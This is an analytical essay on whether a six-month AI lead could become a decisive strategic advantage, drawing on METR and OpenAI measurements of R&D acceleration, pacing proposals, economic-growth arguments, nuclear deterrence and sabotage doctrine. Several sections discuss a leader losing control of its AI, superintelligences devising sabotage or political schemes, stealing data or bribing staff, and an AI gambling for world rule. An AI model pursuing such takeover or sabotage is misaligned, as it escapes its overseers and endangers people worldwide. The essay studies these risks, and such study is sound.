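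METR's estimate has several weak points. The benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so outsiders can't easily replace that evidence. A rival watching public releases might not notice that the leader had sped up.

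Anthropic has its own threshold, which resembles the first test. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it is met when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached this threshold. METR later judged that the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

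In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours. At that pace, with a six-month lead, the leader's AI could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival's AI could. The best public models would take about 22 more months to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, the length Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need. He required success on 80% of such tasks rather than half, so his condition would take longer to meet.

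The time horizon doesn't measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. It would lengthen just as fast if people did all the research and did it well. The tasks are also mostly in software and come with a goal already set, while much of research is deciding what is worth doing.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has a similar limit. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about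 seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

OpenAI attributes the sevenfold acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. The loss was also a poor guide to overall progress in earlier years. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training made the models far more capable. A change in how OpenAI splits text into pieces may also have affected the comparison.

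The fourth measurement comes closest to testing the part of research that people still lead. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent carried out the work. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI's efficiency on the test had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

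This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only carry out other people's experiments. It also bears on the computing bottleneck, since better choices get more out of the same chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at running well-specified experiments but lagging far behind them at choosing goals. We can't tell from eight tasks whether AI could pick a productive direction for a whole company and keep to it for months.

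None of these four studies measured the crossover directly. That would require comparing what AI achieves without people to what people achieve without AI, over a period long enough to produce a better model, and counting the outside research and chips that both rely on. The results are consistent with AI doing much of the work of research and getting better at choosing experiments, while people still supply most of the direction, so the crossover in Bostrom's strict sense probably hasn't happened yet. But it may happen soon, because AI's efficiency at choosing experiments is doubling every three months.

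### How deliberate delay changes the dates

A company can also lengthen a stage on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined legislation under which frontier companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Evaluators would test the model during that time. Amodei opposes a general pause, and work on other models could continue.

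If the wait stopped all of the leader's progress and rivals did not wait too, 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead and the whole margin in Bostrom's example. A 60-day wait would leave one month of that margin. If everyone waited, the result would depend on when the wait fell, as the next table shows for a three-month wait.

| Who waits, and when | Leader finishes | Follower's crossover | Margin | Follower finishes |
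|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months | Month 18 |
| Leader only, at any stage | Month 15 | Month 15 | None | Month 18 |
| Both, before their crossovers | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months | Month 21 |
| Both, after their crossovers | Month 15 | Month 15 | None | Month 21 |

In the last row, both projects follow the same rule and the leader still finishes six months before the follower. But its margin disappears because the wait lengthens the final stretch, giving the follower time to reach its own crossover. A shared waiting period late in the race would therefore improve the follower's position when the leader finished, without shortening the leader's time lead.

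A project might also have to wait more than once. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If two models in a race counted as "much stronger" than their predecessors, two 90-day waits could use up the whole six-month lead. The total delay would depend heavily on how a law defined "much stronger".

On the other hand, the wait would not stop all progress. The company's staff could go on working with its older models, so it would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If research runs at speed *s* with the old model and *n* with the new one, a wait of *w* months sets the company back by

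*w* × (1 − *s*/*n*)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast. A three-month wait then sets research back about three weeks. If the old model makes research twice as fast and the new one makes it ten times as fast, the same wait sets it back 2.4 months. The rule would therefore cause little delay while AI was only a useful assistant, but nearly three months of delay during rapid takeoff. That is also when Amodei's evaluators would have the most to check and the leader would have the most to lose.

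The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It expects this to slow progress more at high capability levels than its other main proposal, which would reserve most of a company's computers for customers and published safety research. If only the leader obeyed the nine-month rule, a rival six months behind would have better AI researchers. The rival could use a model as good as the leader's from six months earlier, while the leader would have to use one from at least nine months earlier.

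American law would bind a leader's American rivals, which are its closest competitors, but not Chinese ones. If Chinese projects are six to ten months behind, one complete 90-day pause would reduce the American lead to between three and seven months. The loss might be smaller if Chinese companies depend on American models, since a pause leaves them with less to copy. In the earlier example, where the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, a three-month pause would close about 41% of the capability gap, compared with 50% for a follower that kept up the same pace on its own.

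The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it, however large the lead had been. A company that slowed down to improve its security might build superhuman AI later but with a longer lead.

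## Whether being far ahead would let the leader stop its rivals

Suppose Bostrom's assumed timeline is right, and the leader is far more capable than anyone else for most of the six months before the follower also reaches strong superintelligence. To gain lasting control, the leader must also turn that capability into power over its rivals before they catch up, and choose to use that power.

### Who the leading system works for

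Grace points out that a very capable AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage if different parties control different copies of it. A company that sold adapted versions of its AI to many organizations might be supplying its rivals. The leader could avoid this by keeping its best system to itself for six months and selling only older models.

The leader would also have to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap between projects, but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI because there would be less time for caution. Losing control would deprive the leader of its advantage, but it wouldn't necessarily protect its rivals, because the AI might disable their projects for its own purposes.

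### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need to attack anyone if its economy could outgrow its rivals' until theirs hardly mattered. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which sets military action aside. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both follow the same accelerating path. At 3% growth a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it produces 128 times as much as the other. For a six-month lead to produce the same gap, output would have to double about every 26 days.

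Davidson thinks trade makes it harder for a leader to pull away from its rivals. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise would give the United States about 70%, although Britain's rise took four centuries.

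Davidson is most troubled by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and much of the new machinery would end up there. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort and would reduce American income in the short run. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made that effort, but he doesn't know whether it would.

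He also asks whether one company could do it, which is a version of Christiano's question about how productive a single team would have to be. He estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines. The table shows how long a company would need to match that if everyone else's capital stayed the same.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Starting with $1 trillion | Starting with $250 billion |
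|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 4.9 months |

Davidson expects capital to double about once a year just after human-level AI arrives, which is far too slow for a company with a six-month lead to outgrow the rest of the world. He became less skeptical while discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* with Kokotajlo and others in the LessWrong comments. There he argues that the calculation should start later, when rapid software progress has ended and AI is much better at designing machines. The company might then have a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time of one month. Even so, six doublings would bring it to only $16 trillion, or 4% of the rest of the world's total. It could outgrow the rest of the world only if the doubling time kept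 shrinking, and Davidson would still bet against it succeeding.

A country or company that got ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether the strongest country could take nearly all of these resources or only a share that matched its economy. In either case, claiming them would preserve an existing advantage, and would probably take much longer than six months.

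### Kokotajlo's case for a faster takeover

Kokotajlo is much more confident. In the discussion on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow everyone else if AI improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, the country started six months ahead, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would sell software, drugs and other products, then spend the income on raw materials and robots. By the time a rival caught up in AI, he argues, the leader would have more than half of the world economy, weighted by how useful each part was for further growth.

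The growth this requires depends heavily on the country's size. If the rest of the world stood still, the United States would have to triple its output to match everyone else's, which would take six months if output doubled every 3.8 months. Israel, which produces about 0.5% of world output, would have to grow about 200-fold, doubling every 24 days to do so in the same time. Davidson accepts that a leader with more than half of the useful physical capital by then could outgrow the world, but he is unsure whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the burst of software progress. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, the largest economic gaps took about ten years to open.

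The timing also depends on whether industry grows along with AI or only afterward. Davidson points out that if software progress slowed while industrial growth still had years to go, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's and could catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expects AI and industry to grow during the same period, leaving no such gap.

Kokotajlo concedes that a lead in time matters much less against a follower with far more chips. He first imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and a six-month lead over the United States, which had more than ten times as much computing power. He withdrew the example because the United States would catch up quickly with that many computers. His revised version assumes that the United States still needs six more months. The importance of chips favors American companies over Chinese ones, but a leading American company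 could be vulnerable if the government pooled its rivals' computers.

### Copying with weaker AI

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how quickly followers could reverse-engineer the leader's products. Kokotajlo argues that if the leader's technology advances at 100 times normal speed, people taking its new products apart will still work at human speed. Davidson replies that other countries would have AI too, and that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with a finished example.

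Kokotajlo answers that AI from six months earlier would be far too slow to keep up. When AI in *AI 2027* makes algorithmic research 100 times as fast, the AI of a project six months behind is not yet as good as the best human researchers. Suppose engineers would normally need two years to copy a new robot. If the follower's AI made them ten times as fast, they would finish in 2.4 months. In that time, a leader working 100 times as fast would make 20 years' worth of normal progress.

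Davidson largely accepts this for a takeoff as fast as that of *AI 2027*. He estimates that a six-month lead would then mean about a millionfold difference in effective computing power, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But a follower might not have to rely on its own AI. If several American companies sold access to equally good systems, a German manufacturer could rent one to copy American products. A company with a monopoly would have a strong reason to refuse such access. The argument for a decisive lead is therefore stronger if the second-best American company is also months behind, which was usually not the case in 2026.

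The leader might also depend on companies it couldn't quickly replace. Davidson's main example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could steal ASML's data, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts the theft would work, because such companies already keep important data offline and in people's heads. He also thinks building the machines without ASML would take many months, even with its suppliers' help.

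Kokotajlo's answer to most of these difficulties is sabotage. A leader that expected a rival to catch up in six months could look for ways to slow it down, and he thinks superintelligences could devise suitable weapons or political schemes in about three months. He gives a chance between 5% and 50% that they could design and build something as advanced as nanoscale robots in that time, using thousands of existing laboratories. Three months would be just enough in Bostrom's example, since the leader would act as the follower reached its crossover.

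Some of these schemes would need no new technology. A leading company might persuade the government to merge all American AI projects to beat China, with the leader's model running on most of the computers and the leader's managers in charge. Davidson finds sabotage of rival companies plausible, but thinks it depends on how good AI is at persuasion and strategy. He calls the possibility of years of sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because ASML could then no longer wait for another customer. The merger seems easier to carry out in three months than building the nanoscale robots, but it could leave the government in control instead of the company.

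### Whether slightly better AI would win a war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leader would be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They point out that an AI might easily defeat opponents who had only today's systems and still have no decisive advantage over opponents with slightly weaker AI. They number successive levels of capability and suggest that, for that advantage, a project might need to be at level 30 while its competitors were at level 15. A six-month lead would amount to 15 levels only if the leader gained about one level every 12 days.

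This objection is strong against anyone who assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first gains total power. It is weaker against Bostrom, because his example assumes a very large gap, though he doesn't show how large a gap a leader would need to win.

Military strength also depends on having many weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could build the large numbers of drones and other important weapons a country needs. A leader that had to increase drone production 1,000-fold would need about ten months even if production doubled every month, and by then a follower six months behind would have caught up in AI.

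Computer attacks are an exception because they don't need factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, as well as technology that could reveal the position of every nuclear submarine. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* mentions similar proposals but warns that, almost by definition, nobody can say in advance what such a "wonder-weapon" would be.

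### The obstacle of nuclear weapons

A country that could win any conventional war might still be unable to dominate a nuclear power. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either. Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, raised this objection with Davidson, who agreed that his essay had overlooked it. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain the technology to disable its rivals' nuclear forces "at some point", though that could be long after the six months were over.

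In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to remove an enemy's ability to strike back. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defenses that stop the missiles. Submarines are the hardest target because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely works through seawater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI might find submarines by combining data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones, but someone would have to build and deploy the sensors, and the enemy could respond with decoys and jamming.

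The attack would also have to be almost perfect. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in a summary that a first strike with a 95% success rate would leave the stakes unchanged. If the arsenal held 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president couldn't test the report without starting a war.

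Nobody gives a good estimate of how many months a superintelligence would need to overcome these defenses. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If research went 100 times faster, 20 years of it would take 2.4 months, but manufacturing and installing millions of sensors would probably not speed up as much. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create a dangerous period before other countries had time to respond.

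However, a leader might not have to defeat a nuclear power to stop its AI project. It could sabotage the project and gamble that the other government would not risk nuclear war over a ruined data center. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend mainly on which side is more willing to risk escalation, and a government that believed its survival depended on the project might be very willing. Nuclear weapons also don't protect American companies from each other. Their main protections against domestic rivals are the law and the government.

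### Rivals that act before the leader finishes

Other countries may sabotage the leader's project before it can benefit from a six-month lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments will disable any project that threatens to give a rival complete dominance. They could begin by spying, then tamper with training runs or attack the data center's power and cooling systems, and use missiles as a last resort. Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that moving data centers underground would be a poor defense because construction could take three to five times as long. Even an attack that only delayed the project by three months would remove the leader's margin in Bostrom's example.

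*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before the project finishes, since they could not stop it afterward. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had advanced, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals can also keep up by stealing research, and if their spying fails, they have more reason to attack.

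A six-month lead might be too short to provoke an attack, because a country that thinks it can catch up has less reason to risk a war. That country might not realize that six months would matter far more near the end of the race than earlier. A short lead could therefore be more dangerous to the follower than a longer one that would alarm it.

Rivals might also notice too late. In Bostrom's example, they have a year before the finish if they notice at the human baseline, but only three months if they notice at the crossover. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American progress closely and thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give it time to respond. But there is no clear point at which ordinary AI research becomes an intolerable threat, and a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and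 colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance of a delay of at least six months. But that delay depends only on the first two estimates, so its chance should be 42%. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that the leader could easily lose its whole lead before reaching superintelligence. Some of the lead might survive if both countries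 then agreed to slow down, which Delaney thinks is possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats of sabotage would hold back AI for long. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and companies might eventually be able to train powerful systems without large data centers. AI could also make projects much harder to hack, leaving only missile attacks. A government might hesitate to launch one, or might start a nuclear war by mistake. Sabotage seems more likely to delay a leader by some months than to stop the race permanently.

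### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A leader that could dominate might decide not to. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for about four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet program. Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have done so. One argued that repeated attacks on Soviet cities might have led to world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

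Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage. One participant in the reading group attributes this to different attitudes to risk. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse, but an AI that cared only about the average payoff might accept. Whether the leader would use its advantage therefore depends partly on whether people still control the leading system and, if they don't, on how the system weighs risks.

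Delaney distinguishes an advantage that would let a country win from one that would let it win while losing almost nothing. With only the first kind, the United States might still prefer to trade with China, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons could survive an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower their estimate of what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back, because the country might not be able to dominate its rival. They rank that outcome no higher than the one in which both sides hold back.

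But a leader whose advantage is about to end has a reason to act quickly. Kokotajlo expects the leader to notice that it will have to share power with a rival in six months, and to look for a way to prevent this. American leaders in 1945 didn't know when their nuclear monopoly would end. An AI company or government that had watched its rivals closely might know roughly when its lead would end, which would make waiting harder.

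Delaney suggests that the United States could try to reassure China by training its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government. The AI would also be trained to block anyone who tried to build an AI without this rule. The promise would have to be in place before the United States reached superintelligence, because other countries would have little power to enforce it afterward. Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to limit itself so strictly.
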